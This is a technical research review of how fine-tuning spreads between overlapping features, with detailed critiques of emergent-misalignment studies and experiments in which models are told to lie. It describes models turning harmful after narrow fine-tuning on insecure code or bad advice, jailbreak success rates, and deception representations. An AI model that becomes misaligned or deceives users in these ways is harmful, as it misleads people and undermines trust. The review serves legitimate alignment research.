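In a model that outputs probabilities, spillover has a source besides shared weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the effect of one step into three factors: the kernel, the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer on the training example, and a factor that arises because probabilities must sum to 1. Raising the probability of an honest answer to a prompt therefore lowers the combined probability of all other answers, including deceptive ones, however the features are arranged.

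Ren demonstrated the kernel's effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the network gave "4" a higher probability when shown a 9, while its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. Some of the pairs Ren found, such as 6 with 7 and 2 with 5, do not look alike the way 4 and 9 do. The kernel's size changed a good deal during training, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed fairly stable after the first phase.

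Predicting an entire fine-tuning run from the starting model needs stronger conditions. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) require the network's output to change almost linearly with its weights and the gradients $\nabla f$ to stay about the same throughout. They tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions when the prompt turned the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank question. Their standard was lenient, since the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They also proved that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, leaves the kernel roughly unchanged when these conditions hold. For large language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*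 (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

Emergent misalignment appears to be a case where the kernel changes during training. Reddy and colleagues measured how well the gradients of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code aligned with the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, a random insecure example aligned better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 43.1%, slightly worse than chance. For a Qwen model, the figures were 55.2% before fine-tuning and 60.4% after. A calculation on the original models would have given little warning, at least with this method, which compresses the gradients and uses only the last four blocks of layers.

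The kernel of an ordinary model does predict more direct kinds of spillover. In the same work, Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 general fine-tuning examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. Removing the 20% that matched most closely before fine-tuning a larger Qwen model cut the success rate of a jailbreak attack from 47.7% to 37%, and the same filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo models.

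### Adam, momentum and large steps

The formulas so far apply to plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam. This optimiser rescales the step for each weight and blends the current gradient with a running average of past ones (momentum).

The rescaling weakens the protection that orthogonal directions give. Early in training, as Malladi and colleagues explain, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each entry in the gradient. For one example and one linear layer, the change in a readout becomes

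$$-\eta\,(r \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g))\,(\mathrm{sign}(x) \cdot x').$$

There are still two factors, but the overlaps are now with sign patterns. Take two orthogonal features in a plane, $w_1 = (2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ and $w_2 = (1, -2)/\sqrt{5}$. A plain step towards feature 1 doesn't affect feature 2. A sign step towards feature 1 moves along $(1, 1)$, which raises feature 1 by 1.34 and lowers feature 2 by 0.45, a third as much. The effect on the other feature is far smaller in high dimensions. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it would typically be about 1.6% of the change in the target, similar to the effect of accidental overlap. This description fails later in training. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

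Momentum adds spillover from examples the model saw several steps earlier. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained small language models to classify sentiment, then news topics. During the second task, the total probability of the old answers fell in all 18 runs, even though the models got better at choosing between those answers in 16 of them. The researchers replayed 13 runs step by step. In every one, the current gradients on balance protected the old answers, while the gradients stored in momentum lowered their probability. Most of the harm came from gradients at least five steps old. Clearing the momentum, while keeping the next step the same size, lowered the final error on the old task in all six combinations of model and random seed tested with Adam.

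The kernel formula drops terms that grow with the square of the step size, so doubling the step doubles the predicted spillover but roughly quadruples the leading error in the prediction. In a sample of steps from two of the models, Ruscio and colleagues found 19 that sharply increased the error on the old task. The first-order prediction accounted for most of the increase in 17 of these steps. In the other two, curvature, which the formula ignores, substantially amplified the increase. In a separate experiment with an OLMo model, one step was predicted to lower the old-task error by 0.13 but raised it by 0.29. For single steps, the formula usually gives the right sign and a fair estimate of the size, but small errors can accumulate over a run.

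### When one feature rises and another falls

Spillover has the same sign as the overlap between two features' directions. If the overlap is −0.5, a shift that raises one feature by 1 lowers the other by 0.5. If it is −1, the features are opposite ends of a single axis, and strengthening one weakens the other by the same amount. If honesty and deceptiveness were related this way, training for honesty would reduce deceptiveness even if no example mentioned deception. If their overlap were +0.5, the same training would increase both honesty and deceptiveness.

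An accidental overlap between two features is as likely to be negative as positive. Learned overlap tends to follow co-occurrence in text, so fine-tuning should tend to strengthen features that usually appear with the target, and may weaken features that are usually absent when the target is present.

In one linear layer, the trigger factor $x \cdot x'$ could reverse the sign if it were negative. It cannot be negative when the layer's inputs come from ReLU neurons, because their outputs are never negative.

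A downward push on an absent feature has no visible effect because the feature is already below its threshold, but the same push weakens the feature when it is present. An upward push can make an absent feature appear, but only once it moves the feature past the threshold.

For whole behaviours, the sign of the effect is calculated from gradients instead of feature directions. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the inner product of a model's total weight change with the gradient of the error on another dataset. To first order, this product equals the change in that error, so a negative value means that fine-tuning has reduced the error on that dataset too.

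Under plain gradient descent, this influence is equal in both directions. If a step that makes answer A more likely also raises the log probability of answer B by some amount, then a step on B from the same weights, with the same learning rate, raises the log probability of A by the same amount. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves this symmetry for single steps. Adam's sign steps break it because they reduce the gradient of the trained answer to its signs, but not the gradient of the other answer.

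### The cost of holding other features fixed

A developer who knows both directions can cancel the spillover between them. Suppose the aim is to raise feature 1 by 1 without changing feature 2, and let $c = w_1 \cdot w_2$. The smallest shift that does this is

$$v = \frac{w_1 - c\,w_2}{1 - c^2}.$$

The corrected shift has a readout of $(1 - c^2)/(1 - c^2) = 1$ along $w_1$ and $(c - c)/(1 - c^2) = 0$ along $w_2$. Its length is $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2} = 1/\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two directions. Without the correction, a shift of length 1 along $w_1$ would be enough to produce the same readout along $w_1$.

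| Overlap | Change in feature 2 without correction | Length of the corrected shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.09 |

When two features have an overlap of 0.2, strengthening one without changing the other at all takes only 2% more movement. At 0.9 it takes 2.3 times as much, and at 1 or −1 it is impossible. A negative overlap requires the same amount of movement as a positive overlap of the same size.

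The correction can disturb other features, though. Suppose features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.9, and a third feature is orthogonal to the first but overlaps with the second by 0.3. A plain shift along $w_1$ doesn't change the third feature, but the corrected shift lowers it by $0.9 \times 0.3 / 0.19$, or about 1.42, which is more than the target rises.

Protecting more features requires a larger shift. With random directions in $m$ dimensions, raising a target by 1 while holding $k$ others fixed takes a shift of length about $1/\sqrt{1 - k/m}$. In 2,304 dimensions, that is 1.33 for 1,000 protected features, 2.75 for 2,000 and about 24 for 2,300. Once the protected directions span the whole space, any nonzero shift changes at least one of the protected features. In the toy model's pentagon, any two of the other features already span the plane. So in a layer with more features than dimensions, it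 is generally impossible to change one feature without changing any others.

If $d$ features in $m$ dimensions have the minimum total squared overlap, a shift $v$ in any direction changes their readouts by amounts whose squares sum to exactly $(d/m)\,|v|^2$. With 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, a plain shift that raises the target by 1 gives a sum of 7.1. The target contributes 1, and the other features share the remaining 6.1, with a typical change of 0.019 each. Holding 1,000 of those features fixed requires a longer shift, so it moves their spillover to the unprotected features and also increases the total. The remainder rises to 11.6, and the typical change in an unprotected feature rises to 0.027. If the spillover is spread widely, though, changes of this size will often stay below the thresholds that later layers apply.

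Even when the feature directions fill the output space, a weight change can avoid interference in a way that an activation change can't, because it can alter the output on some inputs and not others. An update $\Delta A = u v^{\top}$ leaves the output unchanged on every input orthogonal to $v$. A developer could thus protect all of a layer's features on a chosen set of inputs, as long as those inputs don't span the input space. Gradient projection algorithms use the same idea. The method doesn't help when the behaviour to be strengthened and the behaviour to be protected have the same trigger.

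### Which side effects later steps correct

Training can also find the corrected shift without anyone computing it, if the data penalises the side effect. Suppose that training adjusts only a shift in the activations, starting from zero. The error is half the squared distance between the target's change and 1. In a second version, the training data also tests the other feature, by adding half the square of its change to the error. With a step size of 0.5, the other feature changes as follows:

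| Overlap | After 1 step | After 10 steps, tested | After 50 steps, tested | After 50 steps, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The first step is identical in both versions because the other feature hasn't moved yet. In the tested version, later steps also correct the other feature's movement, and gradient descent converges to the same shift $v$ that cancels the spillover exactly. In the untested version, the error reaches zero as soon as the target is right, so the gradient vanishes and the side effect stays. High overlap slows the correction, since the error shrinks at a rate proportional to $1 - c$ in its slowest direction. Short fine-tuning runs may therefore stop before they have separated two closely aligned features, even with suitable data.

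In Ren's digit experiment, the links between similar digits weakened as the network approached convergence, as one would expect when the training set contains every digit. When the network began to classify a 9 as a 4, this produced an error that later training steps corrected.

Narrow fine-tuning has no such examples. A dataset of bad financial advice contains no ordinary questions paired with harmless answers, so answering such questions harmfully doesn't add to the training error. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly grew as the error on the narrow training data fell. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules, to see whether any would teach the advice equally well with less harm elsewhere. With the data unchanged, the choice of schedule made little difference. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour,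 a run with a lower training error than another scored at most about 2 points out of 100 higher on harmlessness.

The two-factor formula also applies to corrective steps. If training on one input has disturbed a model's honesty on many others, training it to be honest on medical questions will restore its honesty on a legal question only to the extent that the two activate the same features. The training data must therefore test a protected disposition across the situations where it matters, or in situations similar enough for the correction to carry over.

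## Experiments on whether overlapping features change together

If two features overlap and have similar triggers, training one should also change the other. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction in small networks, where they choose the features themselves, and in language models, where they have to estimate them. Small networks allow cleaner measurements, but only experiments on language models can show whether this spillover changes a disposition.

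### Small networks with known features

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski and colleagues trained small networks on a sequence of classification tasks. A fixed random network turned the values of 50 invented features into a signal of 2,000 numbers. The trained network had to compress this signal into nine dimensions in one version and five in another, and classify it. Each task used a different set of features. During later tasks, the researchers mixed in stored examples from earlier ones to limit forgetting.

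Throughout training, they activated one feature at a time, recorded the resulting vector, and used its length to measure the feature's strength. To measure crowding, they projected the vectors of all the other features onto this feature's direction and added up the squared lengths of these projections. They then fitted an equation that predicts how quickly a feature gains or loses strength from its current strength, its crowding and the time since the network first encountered it.

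The largest losses occurred in features that were both weak and crowded. Among strong features, crowding mattered much less, and sometimes the relation reversed slightly. Features were also more fragile soon after the network learned them. Networks trained on sparser features had more overlap, but they did not always forget more.

Overlap therefore seems to be a risk mainly for features that the network represents weakly. But Wasilewski and colleagues measured overlap without manipulating it, so the same cause may make weak features both crowded and likely to fade later. Their crowding measure also increases with the length of the neighbouring vectors, so it mixes overlap with the neighbours' strength. The coefficients of the fitted equation varied between runs, but the signs of the main terms stayed the same.

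Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, had more control over what the tasks shared. Their toy network stores 80 features in 20 dimensions and learns five tasks in sequence. The feature vectors $w_i$ are themselves the trainable weights, and readout directions called probes predict each task's target values from the activations $h$. For one probe $r$ and target $y$, a gradient step on a new task changes the vector of feature $i$ on average by

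$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r \cdot h - y)\,f_i\big]\,r,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the new task's inputs. If a feature is never active in the new task, $f_i$ is always zero and its vector doesn't move, however much it overlaps with the features in training. This is the trigger factor from the two-factor formula in its most extreme form. Weight decay removes the protection because it shrinks every vector, including those of inactive features.

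The experimental results were consistent with this. When the tasks had no features in common, the network forgot almost nothing. When every feature was active in every task, forgetting, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.21 if the tasks used the features in the same way and 0.33 if they used them in opposite ways. It was highest, at 0.36, when later tasks did not use the features that earlier tasks relied on. Those features were still active, so training kept changing their vectors, but keeping them readable did not reduce the training error.

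Some of this forgetting came from the readout. When the tasks used the features in the same way, later training lengthened the feature vectors, so the old probes overestimated the features. New probes fitted to the same activations recovered almost all of the lost performance. When the tasks used the features in opposite ways, even new probes showed a loss of 0.16, because the network had rearranged its features into a pattern that was harder to read.

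Adding layers to the networks weakened the protection for inactive features, and some forgetting occurred even when the tasks shared no features. In these deeper networks, several layers determine each feature's vector, and training on one task changes weights that other tasks also use.

Masip and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, an image classifier with an architecture similar to that of language models, on five pairs of image classes in turn. They tracked its features with one sparse autoencoder shared by all five stages of training. As accuracy on earlier pairs fell, the vectors of the important features became shorter, but the overlap between features hardly changed. Rebuilding the output layers to match the features' new directions restored accuracy for the first pair but improved it only marginally for the others. The researchers concluded that the shortening of feature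 vectors mattered more than overlap or output layers that no longer matched the features' directions. In a variant with a single output layer for all ten classes, overlap did seem to matter. They describe both results as preliminary because the network was small and the autoencoder had only 192 entries.

### The overlap between insecure code and toxic text

Minegishi and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to spillover from insecure-code features to toxic ones. They trace the overlap between these features to insecure code and toxic language appearing together in the original training data. In informal online forums, for example, people often use angry or abusive language when they discuss careless coding.

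They fine-tuned five open models on either secure or insecure code. A typical insecure example gives every user full access to a file, while its secure counterpart lets only the owner read it. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for or what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if GPT-4o scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values. None of the original models gave a misaligned answer.

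The researchers used existing sparse autoencoders to find the relevant features. They showed the model examples of secure and insecure code, each followed by a request to classify it, and recorded the autoencoder features at the last token. They kept the 100 features most correlated with the insecure examples and the 100 most correlated with the secure ones. They also kept the 100 features that best distinguished very toxic text from harmless text.

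For each feature on a code list, they found the largest overlap with any toxic feature, then averaged these values over the list. The table shows the results alongside the value expected for random directions. Random overlaps are typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, and the largest of 100 is usually about 2.5 times that.

| Model | Width | Chance | Secure code and toxic text | Insecure code and toxic text | Misaligned outputs after secure code | Misaligned outputs after insecure code |
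|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 2,304 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 4,608 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2,880 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In most of the models, secure-code features are about as close to toxic features as random directions are. Insecure-code features are about four times as close as expected by chance, and nearly eight times in Llama. Results for bad advice were similar. In Gemma-2 2B, the features for incorrect health, career and legal advice overlapped with toxic features by an average of 0.254, 0.270 and 0.280, while those for correct advice stayed near 0.05.

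These averages are far too large to come from crowding alone, but the way the researchers chose the features may have inflated them. A dictionary feature that appears on both the insecure and the toxic list has an overlap of 1 with itself, and Minegishi and colleagues do not describe removing such features. In Gemma-2 2B, 17 shared features out of 100 would raise the average from 0.047 to 0.209, even if the other 83 were no closer to toxic features than secure-code features are. Shared features would still link the two kinds of text, but through features common to both rather than spillover between separate ones.

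The request to classify each example may also have affected which features were selected. The model has probably begun to classify the example by the last token, so some of the selected features may represent a judgement that something is wrong rather than the insecure code itself. However, automatically written descriptions of several insecure-code features mention file paths, user permissions and data operations, so at least some of these features respond to the code.

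The toxic features mostly raise the probability of swear words and insults such as "stupid". Many of the misaligned answers contain no such language, including a proposal to start a cult and an argument that women should not hold power. Features for abusive wording may accompany a general tendency to give harmful answers, but their overlap with insecure code doesn't show that they cause that tendency.

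### Whether the overlap predicts misalignment

Within the Gemma family, larger models had less overlap and produced fewer misaligned outputs after training on insecure code. Minegishi and colleagues treat this as support for their account. The other two models do not fit the pattern. Llama-3.1 8B had the highest overlap of the five but only 35 misaligned outputs, while gpt-oss 20B had about half of Llama's overlap and 81 misaligned outputs. Across all five models, the rank correlation between overlap and misaligned outputs was 0.3. With only five models, this correlation is very weak evidence either way. The dictionaries also came from three different projects, so differences in overlap between model families may partly reflect how researchers built the dictionaries.

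A bigger problem is that fine-tuning Gemma-2 2B on secure code also led to 56 misaligned outputs, even though secure-code features are no closer to toxic ones than chance predicts. More than half of the 97 misaligned outputs after insecure code may therefore have a cause other than feature overlap, such as general damage from fine-tuning a small model. Subtracting the secure-code counts leaves 41 outputs for Gemma-2 2B, 47 for Gemma-2 9B and 6 for Gemma-2 27B, so the counts no longer fall steadily with model size. The rank correlation across the five models then drops to zero.

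Bad advice also reverses the order of the two smaller Gemma models:

| Incorrect advice | Misaligned outputs, Gemma-2 2B | Misaligned outputs, Gemma-2 9B | Misaligned outputs, Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 297 | 546 | 22 |
| Career | 419 | 503 | 14 |
| Legal | 347 | 538 | 28 |

Correct advice led to at most 41 misaligned outputs in any of these cases, so the content of the advice matters. But whatever made Gemma-2 9B more resistant than Gemma-2 2B to insecure code did not protect it against bad advice.

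Within Gemma-2 2B, the comparison between datasets fits the account better. Insecure code has the lowest overlap with toxic text and the fewest misaligned outputs, and all three kinds of bad advice have more of both. But the sizes of these differences are hard to reconcile. Incorrect health advice has about a fifth more overlap than insecure code but produces three times as many misaligned outputs. The advice datasets also differ from the code dataset in that their prompts are ordinary questions, like the eight test questions.

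Minegishi and colleagues also followed Gemma-2 2B during fine-tuning on insecure code. On the test questions, the model's activations became more similar to both the insecure-code features and the toxic features, while their similarity to secure-code features stayed flat. Misaligned outputs increased over the same period. This is the most direct observation of the two groups of features rising together, but some of the rise is automatic because the features overlap, whether or not later layers respond to it.

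The behavioural measurements are also uncertain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies of emergent misalignment use the same small set of questions, and that the results depend on the choice of judge and scoring thresholds. They compared 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a case in which a few harmless examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. Much of this effect came from differences in the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

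### Filtering the training data

If overlap with toxic features causes misalignment, removing the training examples closest to those features should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Gemma-2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations on each example and the toxic feature directions, and removed the most similar half. They also recorded perplexity on insecure code, which is lower when the model predicts the code better.

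| Training data | Misaligned outputs | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Examples that a language model judged dangerous removed | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

The geometric filter reduced the number of misaligned outputs by 34.5%, while random removal made almost no difference. In Gemma-2 9B, it cut the number from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal. The filter looks promising as a practical method, especially since it did not raise perplexity more than random removal did. However, it did not clearly outperform the language-model judge. Counts near 60 would vary by about 8 through random sampling alone, so the difference between 57 and 59 could easily be chance.

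The filter may have worked mostly by removing insecure examples. Minegishi and colleagues do not report how many of the removed examples were insecure, but after filtering, Gemma-2 2B gave 57 misaligned outputs, almost the same as the 56 it gave when they trained it on secure code alone. The perplexities are weak evidence against this explanation. Removing nearly all the insecure code should have made the model worse at predicting such code than random removal did, and it did not. However, the differences in perplexity are small, and secure and insecure code look much alike. A better test would start with insecure examples only, remove the half nearest to toxic features, and compare the result with that of removing a random half.

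Even a positive result in that test would not establish spillover. By this measure, an example is close to the toxic features when the model's activations on it already point along toxic directions. Training on such examples could strengthen the toxic features directly, rather than through their overlap with the features for insecure code. If so, the filter would work because it removed toxic examples that were hard to recognise.

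### The influence of prompts and format

The differences between datasets may have another explanation. Under the two-factor formula, misalignment should be more common on questions that resemble the training inputs, however much the features overlap.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each question were from the average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest questions tended to produce the most harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such relation (−0.07). The correlation after fine-tuning is this strong partly because Li and colleagues averaged questions in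 groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. In the advice datasets, though not in insecure code, questions close to the training prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may have left more room for a harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that prompts resembling the training prompts undergo similar changes in activation. They also tried to predict how aligned individual answers would be after fine-tuning. The original model's activations on each prompt alone explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. A measure of the overlap between insecure code and toxic text cannot predict differences between answers, because it has a single value for the whole training set.

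Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and turned insecure code into answers to requests for programming advice. On average, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. The triggers probably explain part of this difference, since the advice versions look more like the test questions, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The new format also changed what the models learned. In a Qwen model, the direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers after training on medical advice had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction after training on the same advice written as code.

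A related result makes it less plausible that all spillover strengthens the same toxic features. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice acquire nearly the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this in an Olmo model for medical and financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code, however, was −0.04. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered that rate to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from them raised it to 15.3%. Bad advice and insecure code may therefore strengthen different harmful features, even if both groups lie near the toxic features listed by Minegishi and colleagues.

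### Causal evidence for part of the explanation

According to the spillover account, training on harmful data strengthens certain harmful features because they overlap with the training target, and these harmful features then produce the harmful answers. Steering experiments give good evidence for the second step.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on harmful or harmless data in medicine, law and computer security. They compared the two versions of each model and found that harmful data strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusals and for the assistant's own identity. They then steered the harmless versions along about 30 features per model, one at a time.

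About a fifth of these features produced misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering along it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models along random features that fine-tuning had also shifted strongly. At the best steering strength that kept answers coherent, on average the random features made no more than 0.2% of answers misaligned, while the chosen features made between 2.2% and 4.6% misaligned.

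The amount fine-tuning shifted a feature did not predict how well steering along it worked, so a large change in a harmful feature does not show that the feature is a cause. The features that worked for steering were all in the middle layers, whereas Minegishi and colleagues found the greatest overlap with toxic features in the early layers. The two teams used different feature lists and only some of the same models, but the difference in layers is a reason to doubt that the largest overlaps are the ones that matter for behaviour.

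Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found many stories about villains, domination and the abuse of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. If text that strongly activates a harmful feature can fail to make a model misaligned, activating a neighbouring feature is unlikely to be enough by itself. The form of the examples, or the style of text written by a language model, must contribute.

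### The kind of overlap and the missing test

Minegishi and colleagues found that insecure-code features lie much closer to toxic features than secure-code features do in the same layer. This overlap is learned, since a shortage of dimensions alone cannot explain the difference. Shared meaning and co-occurrence could both explain it, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two. Their use of the word "superposition" can therefore mislead, because these features might still lie close together in a model with enough dimensions for every feature.

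The overlaps in the three Gemma models, 0.209, 0.173 and 0.139, are each about four times the chance value for the model's width, so the overlap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. This suggests that the overlap comes from co-occurrence rather than a shared computation, because overlap from a shared computation should persist in wider models. The evidence is weak, however, because there are only three models and they differ in training and dictionaries.

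Cosine similarity between dictionary directions is also an incomplete measure of how features interact. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two dictionary features with similar directions can have similar or dissimilar patterns of activity, and so can two with dissimilar directions, even when the dictionary reproduces the activations exactly. Later layers can also change the angle between two directions, so features that are far apart in one layer may have similar effects on the output. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where removing a feature strongly affected another in the next layer. In 88% of the 38,125 cases they found, none of the relevant cosine similarities reached 0.7. That threshold is far higher than the overlaps in Minegishi and colleagues'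 study, and the experiment involved no training, but the result shows that a low cosine similarity cannot rule out a strong connection.

Averaging the largest overlaps causes a further problem. If training raises many features at once, the total push on a toxic feature $j$ is

$$\sum_i a_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the change in feature $i$. A hundred overlaps of 0.02 with the same sign would push a toxic feature as hard as two overlaps of 1. Negative overlaps would partly cancel the push, but they disappear when researchers record only the largest value for each feature. The sum is closer to what the spillover account requires. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how much fine-tuning changed each feature on the test questions.

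If overlap of this size does cause the problem, correcting it would take only a small change. Even at Llama's overlap of 0.303, a shift that raises one feature while holding the other fixed is only about 5% longer than one that lets the other change. But training on insecure code alone would not produce this correction, because it does not penalise the side effect.

Minegishi and colleagues call their evidence primarily correlational. They propose changing the distance between features directly to see whether misalignment changes with it. The training data and prompts would need to stay the same. In a language model, researchers could rotate the toxic directions away from the insecure-code directions before fine-tuning, and adjust the later layers so that the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start. The spillover account predicts that the altered model would end up less misaligned than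 the original after the same training. Blocking the toxic directions during fine-tuning would not be enough to test this account, because it could prevent harm regardless of how the toxic features became stronger.

Changing the overlap between two features in a language model would be difficult, because many parts of the model read the same features. The experiment would be much easier in a network like the one Masip and colleagues built. Researchers could set the overlap to a series of values from −0.9 to 0.9, train the network to strengthen one feature, and measure the other. Repeating this with shared and with separate triggers would show how much the overlap and the shared triggers each contribute, and whether the second feature weakens when the overlap is negative.

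## Whether honesty and deception rise and fall together

Training a model to be honest, which developers usually expect to reduce deception, could also make it better at lying. A liar has to know the truth in order to avoid it, and the training may give the model a clearer representation of the truth. Whether the model gets better at lying depends on how it arranges the features behind honesty and deception, and on what the training examples reward.

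Whether honesty and deception rise and fall together also depends on whether one measures the tendency to deceive or the ability to do so. The tendency is how often a model misleads people when it could answer honestly, while the ability is how well it misleads them when it tries, such as when a user asks it to play a liar in a game. A model can be good at deceiving people and almost never do it.

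A model's tendencies trade off partly because the probabilities of its possible answers add up to one. When honest answers become more likely, all other answers together become less likely. Honest answers and lies can both become more common only if mistakes, refusals and evasions become rarer, as when a model learns facts it used to get wrong. A drop in lying on the trained questions is therefore weak evidence about the model's internal features.

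### Three possible arrangements

Honesty and deception could be opposite ends of one direction, with an overlap of −1. They could have separate directions with almost no overlap. Or they could be separate tendencies that draw on a common component, such as a representation of what is true. The three arrangements predict different effects of training a model to be honest:

| Arrangement | Tendency to deceive | Ability to deceive |
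|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends of one direction | falls | falls |
| Separate directions | falls only through the arithmetic trade-off | hardly changes |
| Separate tendencies with a shared truth component | can fall | rises if training sharpens the truth component |

A small calculation shows why a measured overlap may not settle which arrangement a model has. Let $t$ be a direction for how clearly the model represents the true answer, and let $p$, orthogonal to $t$, be a direction for misleading the user. Suppose that honest answering depends on the readout along $u = \alpha t - \beta p$ and deceptive answering on the readout along $v = \alpha t + \beta p$, with $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. Their overlap is

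$$u \cdot v = \alpha^2 - \beta^2 .$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the overlap is 0.28. A shift of length 1 then has these effects:

| Direction of the shift | Honest answering | Deceptive answering |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ (clearer truth) | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| $-p$ (less misleading) | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| $u$ (honest answering as a whole) | +1 | +0.28 |

The same two directions can rise together, or one can rise while the other falls, depending on whether training teaches the model new facts or rewards it for being candid about facts it already has. If $\alpha = \beta$, the overlap is zero even though both readouts depend on $t$, so a cosine similarity near zero could mean either that the directions are separate or that they share a component. The calculation treats lying as a sum of two parts, but a real model may need several steps to lie, such as retrieving the true answer and then replacing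 it.

### A shared representation of what is true

There is good evidence that a model represents the truth before it lies. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave language models true and false statements and told them either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two resulting directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers where true and false statements first separated. They became orthogonal in the middle layers and nearly opposite in the later ones. The pattern held across a wide range of the study's 156 instructions to lie.

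On questions the model usually got wrong out of ignorance, without any instruction to lie, its activations separated true from false less clearly than when it was told to lie, and no single direction described the difference well. This fits the idea that lying, unlike being mistaken, requires a representation of the truth.

The near-opposite directions in the later layers are weaker evidence that honesty and deception are opposites. A lying model has to answer "False" to a true statement, so any direction that separates the two answers will reverse when the instruction changes from telling the truth to lying. Yang and colleagues also found a similar rotation when the model described where an object was from another person's viewpoint, which involves no deception.

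To look for causes, Yang and colleagues took honest runs and replaced the outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in answers and also produced the rotation, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but don't claim that one produces the other. If so few heads turn a represented truth into a false answer, training might be able to change those heads without changing the truth representation, but these experiments involved no training.

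*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that a few sparse autoencoder features reversed sign when the instructions changed from truthful to deceptive. The paper does not test whether those features cause the false answers.

Adding context alone also moves truth directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters write completions that supported or refuted a statement, with and without an accompanying passage. For each statement, they compared the direction from false to true in the two conditions. The two directions were almost orthogonal in the early layers, came closer together in the middle ones, and then either settled or moved apart again, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training moved the direction further than passages that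 agreed with it. A change in the truth direction is therefore weak evidence of deception by itself.

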